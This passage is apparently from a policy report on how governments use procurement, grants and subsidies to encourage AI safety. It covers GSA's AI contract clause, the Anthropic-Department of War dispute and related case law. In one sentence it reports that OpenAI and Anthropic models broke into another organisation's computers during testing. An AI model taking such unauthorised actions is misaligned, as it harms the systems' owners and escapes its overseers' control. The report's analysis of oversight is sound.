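The simple model leaves out competitors, and AI developers often say that safety work slows them down relative to their rivals. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams compete over many rounds for one large prize. A team that takes precautions pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while a team that skips them avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s. If a team wins after skipping precautions, there is a probability r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

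Two careless teams reach the prize s times as fast as two careful ones, but lose it with probability r. Teams are therefore better off overall if all take precautions when r > 1 − 1/s. But a careful team racing a careless one gets none of the prize, so copying leads teams towards precautions only when r > 1 − 1/(3s). If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. The dilemma arises when r is between the two thresholds, because every team would be better off if all were careful, but the race makes them careless.

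Han and colleagues then let careful teams give up some of their own speed to slow a careless rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, or to speed up another careful team. In the dilemma zone, punishment worked better than rewards in most cases, even when it was inefficient. If a punisher gives up as much speed as it takes away, and that amount is three-quarters of the careless team's speed, the upper threshold falls from 78% to about 56%. Rewards worked better only when they were large and added much more speed than the rewarding team gave up.

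Below the 33% threshold, the ranking reverses. Very efficient punishment made teams careful where speed was the better choice in the model, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards did not have this effect. They recommend rewards when a technology's risk is unknown and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high.

This supports attaching duties to public money, which gives a careful firm something its careless rival does not get. But the low-risk result depends on the questionable assumption that a disaster harms only the team that caused it. If it also harmed the public, carelessness would be best for everyone in fewer cases, and there would be less reason to worry about over-regulation. The incentives in the model also come from rivals rather than a government, and the teams see each other's choices after every round, while a government buyer usually does not see firms'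 choices that often.

### Cars, cybersecurity and vaccines

American car safety is the most encouraging precedent. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices required by its purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). The law did not restrict what carmakers sold to anyone else. The GSA's standard, published by its Federal Supply Service as *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), took effect on 28 September 1966, 25 months after Congress passed the law.

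By then, a broader law had almost overtaken the purchasing rule. On 9 September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that let the government set safety standards for every new car. Congress told the new regulator to base its first standards on existing ones, and the GSA's were among the main sources. The purchasing rule therefore gave the regulator a tested starting point, but it probably did little to bring about the law, which owed more to public anger about road deaths and to Ralph Nader's campaign against the car industry.

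The government then had trouble holding the cars it bought to more than the general standards. Walberg (1968), in a magazine for fleet managers, reported that the GSA was considering smaller cars because prices were rising, the law allowed it to pay only $1,500 for a sedan, and too few companies were bidding. In the terms of the model, V was too low. In 1970 the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, urged the GSA to "again undertake" standards above the general ones, which implies that it had stopped. The 1964 rule is still in force, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 40, §17102*, but every new car now has to meet federal safety standards anyway.

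The cybersecurity rules lasted longer without a general law behind them, but checks on compliance were weak. Defence suppliers had to meet the NIST requirements by the end of 2017, and the Defense Department mostly took their word that they had. In 2019 it announced a certification scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would check many of them. The first phase began in November 2025 and still relied on self-assessment. Compulsory outside checks were due to start on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended them.

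Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, attributes the pause to high costs and a shortage of assessors. GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* gives an official estimate of $105,000 to $118,000 for each outside assessment. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, a blog post by a company that sells compliance services, put the share of certified firms at 1.4%. There were only about 100 assessment organisations, although experts quoted by Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, thought the scheme needed thousands. If each organisation completed one assessment a week, assessing the remaining 75,000 or so firms would have taken about 15 years.

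The department's research suggested that many firms would leave defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). These firms fit the bottom row of the table above, where the contract is worth less to a small supplier than the cost of complying. The department received more than 1,100 responses after the suspension, and over half supported it, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies that wanted to avoid the audits had a reason to respond, so this support is weak evidence of whether the audits would have improved security. By late October a task force had outlined its next steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

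Thousands of firms still owe the scheme's security duties, government teams check some of them, and a false affirmation can still lead to a fraud case. But almost nine years after the original deadline, the department has no general independent check on whether its suppliers comply. An AI safety clause that depended on outside auditors could face the same shortage, because few organisations can test a frontier model.

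The vaccine rule failed at the first step, legal authority. On 9 September 2021 President Joe Biden ordered agencies to put a COVID-19 safety clause in most new contracts for services and construction. Guidance published two weeks later required vaccination for employees who worked on those contracts and anyone who shared a workplace with them. The clause covered subcontractors "at any tier". According to National Law Review, a court blocked the rule nationwide on 7 December 2021, before the vaccination deadline of 18 January 2022.

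The rule lasted about three months, but it changed behaviour because some contractors acted before they had to. Boeing, for example, told its American staff to get vaccinated, then dropped the requirement after the court order. An appeal court narrowed the order in August 2022 to the states and the builders' association that had sued, but the White House budget office told agencies still not to enforce the rule. Biden revoked it in May 2023.

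### What American law allows

The Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) explains where the power to set conditions comes from. The Supreme Court said in 1940 that the federal government can choose its suppliers and set the terms of its purchases. But that power belongs first to Congress, so a president who wants to add a condition must find a law that allows it. Biden relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, whose purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of purchasing.

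Biden's lawyers argued that vaccinated workers would take less sick leave, so contracts would run more efficiently. The judges thought this argument would probably fail. They read the act as letting the president direct how officials use their existing purchasing powers, and they found no provision that gave those officials power over vaccination. According to JD Supra, the court also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

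Other courts have been more permissive. In 1979 an appeal court in Washington upheld President Jimmy Carter's order that large contractors follow his limits on pay and prices, a condition similar to one Britain had imposed four years earlier. The judges accepted that lower wages and prices could reduce the government's costs. In 1996 the same court struck down an order by President Bill Clinton against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed the practice and a purchasing condition cannot take away a right that another federal law protects.

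An AI safety condition would be easiest to defend if it applied to the system an agency was buying. An unsafe system costs the agency money, so the link to efficiency is plain. A president would find it much harder to defend requiring a supplier to change how it trains models the government never uses. Congress could impose that duty by statute, the method it used to set conditions for the government's own cars in 1964, though the Constitution would still limit conditions that restrict a company's speech.

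Conditions that rest on a president's order are also easy to remove. In 1965, Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment and to take active steps towards equal opportunity. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 without a vote in Congress.

American states also face limits on how they use their purchasing power. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Court treated the purchasing policy as regulation because it punished misconduct that Congress had left to federal authorities.

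### What European law allows

In the European Union, the main limit on conditions in public contracts is that they must relate to what the authority is buying. The 2014 directive on public procurement lets buyers set social and environmental conditions, which can cover how a supplier makes a product as well as the product itself. A buyer cannot, however, require a company to adopt a general policy on social or environmental responsibility. Conditions must also be proportionate and treat bidders from every member state equally.

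The EU's Court of Justice has applied these limits several times. In 2008 it rejected a rule in the German state of Lower Saxony that required contractors on public building projects to pay the wages set in a local collective agreement, because the agreement did not bind builders generally. In 2012 it found that a Dutch province buying coffee had worded its requirement for "socially responsible business" too vaguely. The province could ask for fair-trade qualities but could not insist on a particular label.

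The most relevant case for AI involved an Austrian authority that gave extra marks to bidders for the renewable electricity they could supply beyond the amount it wanted to buy. In 2003 the court ruled that this extra supply had nothing to do with the contract. By the same reasoning, a ministry could require tests of the AI model it was buying but probably not of the developer's other models. The court added that a buyer breaks the rule of equal treatment if it sets a criterion but cannot check what bidders tell it. European buyers that want to reward safer AI will therefore need a test that they or somebody they trust can carry out.

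## Safety terms in government purchasing of AI

Governments promote AI whenever they buy a lot of it, even if they only want office software. A large public contract gives a developer revenue, a reputation for reliability and thousands of officials who learn to use its product.

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, negotiates prices for the whole US government under its OneGov programme. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their office products for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. GSA has since brought in smaller firms. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a deal under which a Maryland company will discount its licences and pilot projects until 30 September 2028.

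The American military spends far more. In mid-2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the Army agreed to buy up to $10 billion of software and services from Palantir over ten years. The military may spend much less than these limits. Britain has promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for AI hardware from British start-ups.

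A price of $1 is good for taxpayers, but it leaves officials almost nothing to withhold if the supplier breaks the contract's terms. The supplier's main reason to comply is then the hope of a profitable renewal.

### The budget office memos

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to use and buy AI. GSA's terms draw on two OMB memos, and a third covers how agencies use the AI they have.

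The April 2025 memo M-25-21 is the most relevant to safety. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for important decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who run it and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

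M-25-22, issued the same day, tells agencies buying AI to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent, avoid depending on one supplier and favour American products. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces GSA's clause to this memo.

M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order also requires agencies to charge a supplier for removing its system if they end the contract because the supplier violated its terms.

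All three memos bind officials, so they affect a developer only when an agency puts their requirements into a contract. A later president can withdraw them, just as Trump's budget office replaced those from Joe Biden's. The two April memos also exclude national security systems, where a model's mistakes could do the most damage.

### What GSA's clause requires

GSA announced the final version of clause 552.239-7001 on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which lets the agency depart from its own regulations immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow. The text is in memo RGO-2026-01, which Koses first issued in January as GSA's senior procurement executive (Koses 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*).

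Under the memo's general rules, new terms apply to tenders issued after they take effect. Officials can add them to an existing contract only with "appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier must get something in return. GSA planned to put the clause into its largest set of standing contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November. Ramsden and Loring (2026) expected suppliers to have 60 days, until early January 2027, to accept it.

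According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley, the clause covers chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar products that rely on a language model, if the government's data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a supplier's private use of AI. It also excludes systems without a language model, such as face recognition and much of the software that scores benefit claims.

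A supplier must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its output much more biased or makes its answers less accurate. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm the supplier found. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so officials may already be using the altered model.

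This is the clause's most direct safety term, but it only requires suppliers to report. A supplier that removes a safeguard still complies if it reports the removal on the sixth day. The reporting period may never begin if a supplier doesn't check its safeguards after an update.

A supplier that materially violates the clause must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. This requirement is narrower than the one in the first draft, of March 2026, which asked for reports of incidents within 72 hours, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026). If a product sold to an agency broke into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic models did during testing, the final clause would require its supplier to report this within 72 hours only if the break-in also violated the clause. New York's RAISE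 Act has the same deadline, but the safety incident itself triggers it.

**Testing and suspension.** The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Zava notes that the tests can run on the product as officials use it, and that the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools. The right to test the product in use is valuable because a separate demonstration model could behave differently. The government can also suspend its use of the model at any time (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

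The testing term sets no pass mark and does not require anyone to run a test. An agency that buys a chatbot to summarise letters is unlikely to have staff who can check whether it would help with a cyberattack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests unreleased models by agreement, would be the obvious body to run such checks. Suspension stops only the government's own use, so the supplier can still sell the model to everyone else.

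Suppliers of AI agents must provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, the models it used and the sources it retrieved, as far as the product performs and records those functions. Before replacing a model, a supplier must make reasonable efforts to let officials try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. If another company controls the model's retirement, the supplier need only pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access.

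The flow-down requirement makes the supplier put the clause into its contracts with subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, but the final text counts a company as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. If an integrator downloads a model with public weights, runs it on its own servers and sells the result to an agency, the model's developer never sees the agency's data. The safety terms therefore apply to the integrator but not the developer, and the integrator may know little about how the model was trained.

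### From the March draft to the final text

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed the government to use AI products for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred those products from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. For example, a developer's rule against helping with mass surveillance could not have justified a refusal if the surveillance was lawful. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) discusses the draft alongside Anthropic's dispute with the military over the same issue.

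GSA published a second draft of its AI contract clause on 17 June and asked for comments. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists the ban on policy-based refusals among the terms GSA dropped. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a narrower licence, a chance for suppliers to correct a breach before termination, and a cap on what they would pay for removing a system.

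| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI that a contractor supplies or uses in its work (March) | Language-model products that the government buys |
| Refusals under the supplier's policies | Forbidden (March) | Ban dropped in June |
| Foreign AI | Banned (March), then disfavoured (June) | Origin and ownership terms, with exceptions for fully open models |
| Flow-down | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers (June) | Subcontractors that handle government data |
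| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem (June) | At any time |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

Industry objected most strongly to the flow-down terms. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft covered companies that had never signed a government contract. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the duties unworkable for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Such a developer may not know that an integrator has used its model, let alone agree to terms. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that position.

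Nvidia's principle suits data protection, since a company that never holds a secret cannot leak it. It suits safety less well, because the developer that trained a model decides much of what the model can do and how easily users can get round its safeguards. A clause designed around safety would have put duties on the developer wherever the data went.

BSA, which represents software companies, objected to tests that suppliers cannot see and wanted GSA to use widely available methods. Secrecy is reasonable for tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers could train a model to pass a published test. It is harder to defend for tests of "ideological content", because suppliers who cannot see the tests have no way of knowing what the government would count as a failure.

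The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app developers, asked for terms that vary with risk. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) said in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that the clause's scope was unclear and that it conflicted with normal commercial practice. GSA narrowed the scope. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir criticized the June draft, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

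### Safety, data, origin and politics

The full title of the clause refers to safeguarding data, and safety accounts for a minority of its terms.

| Purpose | Terms in the final text |
|---|---|
| Safety | Notice of weakened safeguards, tests for safety, records of what AI agents did |
| Data | Limits on who sees government data, deletion of it at the end of the contract, including any model weights tuned on it |
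| National origin | Requirements on foreign ownership and control |
| Political neutrality | Efforts at "objectivity", tests for ideological content, documents on the "unbiased AI principles" on request |
| Continuity | Access to a replacement model before the old one goes |

The right to suspend serves all five. The neutrality terms are weaker than they were. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the pared-back text leaves officials less room to "force the hand of a vendor", but that they could still do so. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, said the changes show how "unworkable" the original requirement was. Both are quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

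Some terms could work against safety. The clause overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it. GSA's general rules also forbid a supplier to suspend a service on its own authority, even if it believes an agency has broken the agreement. The supplier must keep working while it pursues a legal claim. A developer that found an agency using its model dangerously could therefore object but could not cut off access, unless the contract gave it that right.

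The remedies are also limited. If the government ends an order because of a supplier's breach, the supplier is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value. That cap is $50 million on a $200 million order, but 25 cents on an order at the 2025 price of $1. GSA's rules also bar it from demanding a formal certification from suppliers unless a statute allows one, so the clause has no equivalent of the annual affirmation that exposes defence suppliers to fraud cases. A supplier could still face a fraud case if its invoice conceals a serious breach.

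The clause covers GSA's own contracts and the standing contracts other agencies buy through, but no equivalent applies to every federal purchase. Lawyers and industry figures have urged the FAR Council, which writes the government-wide purchasing rules, to set standards for AI, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

### Europe, Britain, Canada and California

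Few governments outside Washington require a standard safety clause when they buy AI, but several require their officials to check what they are buying.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Must officials use it? | Effect on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Yes, in the GSA contracts it covers | Binding once they sign |
| European Union | Model contractual clauses for AI | No | Binding only if a buyer adds them |
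| United Kingdom | AI Playbook and purchasing guidance | No, apart from a duty to publish records | Whatever the individual contract contains |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, in most federal departments | Must allow access and testing |
| California | Rules on buying generative AI | Yes, in state departments | Must disclose generative AI in their bids |

The European clauses are the most detailed. Procurement specialists wrote them with the European Commission's support, building on the city of Amsterdam's terms, and updated them in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and follows the AI Act closely. Before delivery, the supplier must set up risk management, document the system, make human oversight possible, and test accuracy and security. The buyer can audit the results. A lighter version covers other systems.

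A public body that used the full version today would get protection that the law does not yet provide, because the AI Act's rules for most high-risk uses do not start until December 2027. Using it is voluntary, however, and a small town that wants a chatbot may prefer the supplier's standard contract. The Commission's newer proposal on public purchasing, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would be compulsory, but Covington's summary of it describes "sovereignty" requirements for cloud suppliers, which are closer in purpose to GSA's terms on national origin than to model safety.

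Britain relies mostly on guidance. Its 2025 AI Playbook tells officials to keep meaningful human control and to involve purchasing staff early. Central departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, but suppliers have no such duty. Since 2014, however, companies bidding for certain central government contracts that involve personal data have needed a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials. The government could easily require a similar certificate for AI if a competent body existed to issue it.

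Canada's directive has been compulsory since 2020. A department that wants to automate a decision fills in a questionnaire, which assigns the system one of four impact levels. The higher levels require outside review and a human to make the final decision. A department that buys a proprietary system must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outside reviewers examine it if necessary. This resembles GSA's testing right but also covers simple scoring software, which GSA's clause does not.

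In California, suppliers have had to disclose generative AI in their bids since 2024, and departments must assess the risk before they buy. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to work on certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. A 2023 Connecticut law requires impact assessments for the state's own AI systems. Trump's order against state AI laws does not target the states' own purchasing, so these rules are less exposed to federal challenge than state laws on frontier AI.

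### How much leverage a buyer has

A safety term can change a developer's behaviour only if the developer wants the contract enough to accept the term. Public contracts are a small part of the largest companies' revenue.

Anthropic's defence agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company put its annualised revenue, meaning recent monthly sales multiplied up to a full year, at $14 billion. The contract's share was therefore

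$100 million ÷ $14,000 million = 0.7%.

By April Anthropic was reporting revenue at a rate of more than $30 billion a year, which reduced the share to 0.3%. To reach 5%, the government would have had to spend $1.5 billion a year with Anthropic, 15 times the agreement's annual maximum. Stanford HAI counted $4.6 billion in American public AI contracts over more than a decade, about eight weeks of Anthropic's revenue at the April rate.

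The government has much more influence over companies that specialise in serving it. Palantir earned about 41% of its 2025 revenue from the US government ($1.86 billion of $4.48 billion). But Palantir mostly builds products on other companies' models. It can log what officials do, restrict access and choose a safer model, but it cannot retrain the models.

Direct revenue somewhat understates the government's influence. Banks and hospitals may take a federal contract as evidence that a product is secure, and classified work lets a company learn early what the military will want next. There are no public estimates of what either benefit is worth, and a developer that already sells to most large companies has less need for an official endorsement.

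Even a supplier that accepts a safety term may apply it only to the government. Let A be the yearly cost of applying the term to every customer, including lost sales, and S the cost of maintaining a separate government version. A company that accepts the term will change its product for everyone only if

A < S.

Suppose an agency demands a stricter filter that would annoy ordinary users and cost the company $30 million a year in lost sales. If a separate version for the agency costs $10 million, the company will build one. Suppose instead that the agency wants a test of whether the underlying model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the test costs $2 million and changes nothing for other customers, the company will run it once on the model everybody uses, and any fixes will benefit all of them.

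AI companies already offer separate versions of their products for government use. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude Gov models for national security customers that June. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models to refuse less often than its public models when officials work with classified material.

A developer can easily give different customers different filters, logs and refusal rules. Tests of the underlying model apply to every customer's version, and the weights have to be protected everywhere they are stored, because a thief needs only one copy. A government that wants its purchasing to make AI safer for everyone should therefore use its limited leverage to require testing and security. Such terms are also the easiest to defend in court, because they concern the model the government is buying. GSA's clause gives the government a right to test,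 but it does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before selling.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The clearest recent example of a government using its purchasing power on a frontier developer is the US military's dispute with Anthropic, in which the military pushed for fewer usage restrictions. Anthropic's contract did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

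In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. He then gave Anthropic until 27 February to allow all lawful uses of its technology. The company refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the technology, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for companies with links to foreign adversaries.

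The department argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not a private supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. It said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, and that existing law and policy already covered them. It also feared that a company with strong views might limit or withdraw a system during an operation. That is a serious concern for any army, and GSA's rule against unilateral suspension reflects a similar concern.

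Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without a human. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy data on Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company pointed out that the government had threatened both to label it a security risk and to use emergency powers to compel it to supply its model, and that the second threat would make sense only if the model were essential.

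If the department really did not want the two uses, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, so the dispute was mostly about who decides which uses are allowed. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and relied on references to existing law, its technical safeguards and its staff to prevent the same abuses. A few days later, it added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance. A limit that refers to existing law is weaker than a separate contractual ban because it can loosen when the law changes.

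Both sides accepted that the department could stop buying from Anthropic, but they disagreed over whether it could legally punish the company as well. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which threatened far more than the $200 million agreement. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would have been 14% of its revenue in February, 20 times the share that came from the contract. In the simple model of acceptance, the government had made refusal more expensive while the value of the contract stayed the same.

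Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations on 26 March. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. The government appealed.

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court has since ruled for the department, reading the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act broadly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Unless a higher court overturns that ruling, the department can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the act, whatever happens in the San Francisco case.

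Law360 expects contractors to be more careful about publicising disputes with the department. If so, the public would learn less about which safety limits the military has asked developers to remove. The public learned about this dispute because Anthropic refused openly, and a company with a larger share of its revenue at stake might have agreed in private.

In June, by contrast, GSA dropped its proposed prohibition on policy-based refusals after one round of public criticism. Its March draft had made a similar demand of civilian suppliers only days after the ban on Anthropic. Military contracts do not go through this kind of public comment. California also reacted in March, when Newsom ordered state officials to make their own assessment whenever the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk.

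The appeal court's reading of the act may still apply after the administration that won it leaves office. A later government could try to use the same power against a developer that protects its model weights poorly, and it would have a stronger case because the act is about sabotage, tampering and stolen data.

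## Safety terms in grants, subsidies and access to computing

Governments often attach terms to grants, subsidies and free computing time, but very few of these terms concern the safety of AI models. A government that pays for a chip factory or gives a start-up free time on a supercomputer usually receives no product it can test, unlike a ministry that buys a chatbot, so its terms have to govern what the recipient does with the help.

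### Kinds of condition

Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023), in *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, classify the terms that governments attach to support for business. They count a term as a condition only if it requires something extra that the company would normally regard as a cost, such as training workers or cutting emissions. A requirement to spend a grant on research does not count, because the company is only doing what the money pays for. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would meet their definition.

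They sort conditions along four dimensions:

- The behaviour the condition targets. The common targets are fair access to the resulting products, a socially useful direction for the firm's work, a share of the profits, and reinvestment in things like research.
- Whether the terms are fixed for everyone or negotiated with each recipient.
- How the state and the firm share losses and gains.
- Whether anyone can measure compliance, and who does it.

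| Example | Behaviour | Terms | Losses and gains | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip subsidies, limits on expansion in China | Direction | Fixed by law | Firm repays everything after a breach | Factory capacity |
| US chip subsidies above $150 million | Profit-sharing | Negotiated | State shares unusually high returns | Cash flow |
| Horizon Europe grants for AI research | Direction | Mostly fixed, with extra ethics terms for some projects | EU bears the loss | Reviewers' judgement |
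| Free time on a public supercomputer | Direction | Fixed by each call | State bears the loss | Hours used, final report |
| A grant that requires a frontier safety test | Direction | Either | Depends on the clawback | Test results |

The last row describes a possible condition, whose main weakness is measurement. Officials can count the production lines in a factory, but test results for a model's ability to help with a cyberattack depend on how hard the testers try to elicit it.

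Mazzucato and Rodrik also separate conditions a firm must meet to qualify for support from conditions it must meet afterwards. Including a safety plan in a grant application is an example of the first kind, and testing a model before release is an example of the second. The second kind is more useful for frontier AI, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

One test of a condition is whether it makes the firm do something it would not have done anyway. A grant that required OpenAI to publish a safety framework would fail this test, because California already requires OpenAI to publish one. The same condition would be a new requirement for a start-up that earns $5 million a year.

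### What existing programmes ask for

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. A recipient may not materially expand chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. It also may not do certain joint research or license sensitive technology with organisations tied to those countries. If it breaks either rule, the government can take back the full award with interest, according to Crowell & Moring.

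These limits cover what a company does in other countries with its own money. Officials can impose them without interpreting their powers broadly because Congress wrote them into the statute. The limits were still difficult to draft. The original rule defined a material expansion as one that raised the capacity of "an existing facility" by more than 5%, which suggested that a company could build a new factory in China. Officials said in the Federal Register that they had not intended this. A safety term that covered only changes to an existing model would have the same gap for new models.

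A later government can also trade conditions away. When the United States took its stake in Intel in August 2025, it gave up the profit-sharing and clawback terms on the $2.2 billion it had already paid the company.

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, comes closer to AI safety. Applicants who plan to use or develop AI must explain in their proposal how the system will be technically robust, meaning accurate, reproducible and able to deal with failures, in proportion to the risk it poses. They also fill in an ethics self-assessment with questions about AI. Experts screen the proposals and can add requirements, such as an independent ethics adviser, which then become part of the grant agreement. The Commission can reduce or end the grant if the recipient breaks them. But the robustness check is mostly a judgement about a written plan, and the finished model does not have to pass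 a standard test.

Access to public computing depends mainly on who the user is and what the project is for:

- The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has led since 2024, serves researchers and teachers at American institutions, along with some small firms that hold federal grants. Its first call favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI. The task force that designed the resource had recommended an ethics advisory board and a review of proposals for their effects on privacy and civil rights.
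- The UK's AI Research Resource is for British researchers and companies. UKRI normally asks applicants to discuss the ethical implications of their work, and the computing centres have rules on acceptable use.
- The EU's supercomputers give start-ups and small companies free hours through competitive calls, for civilian purposes only.
- India subsidises computing for start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies whose projects officials approve.

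None of these programmes appears to have a general rule requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, report safety incidents or publish a safety framework as a condition of support. The chip subsidies have no such rule either. Horizon Europe's robustness requirement comes closest. Individual calls can add terms, and developers remain subject to laws such as the EU AI Act.

### A condition that discourages regulation

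The most prominent American attempt to steer AI policy with a funding condition was meant to stop states from regulating AI. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which divides $42.45 billion among the states by formula to connect homes that lacked fast internet. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use the money to secure a ten-year halt to state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell said the plan held the programme's $42 billion "hostage", according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The plan failed when the Senate struck the halt from the budget bill.

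President Trump's order of December 2025 was another attempt, with less money at stake. His administration had pushed states towards cheaper technology, which left about $21 billion of the budget unspent. Section 5 of the order directed the Commerce Department, as far as federal law allows, to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of this money meant for purposes other than building networks (Federal Register, 2025). It also directed every agency to consider limiting its discretionary grants to states that had no such law, or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

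State legislators responded to the threat before the department had written any rule. In Louisiana, they withdrew three AI bills after hearing that the administration opposed them and that broadband money was at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). One would have regulated insurers' use of AI, another protected musicians' voices and likenesses, and the third required employers to disclose when they automate work with AI. Representative Vincent Cox, who sponsored two of them, said that "our rural parishes need broadband". A Missouri bill stalled for similar reasons. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nicola, told colleagues "an executive order is not law", but a fellow Republican answered that the bill was not worth the risk to rural broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers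 fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026).

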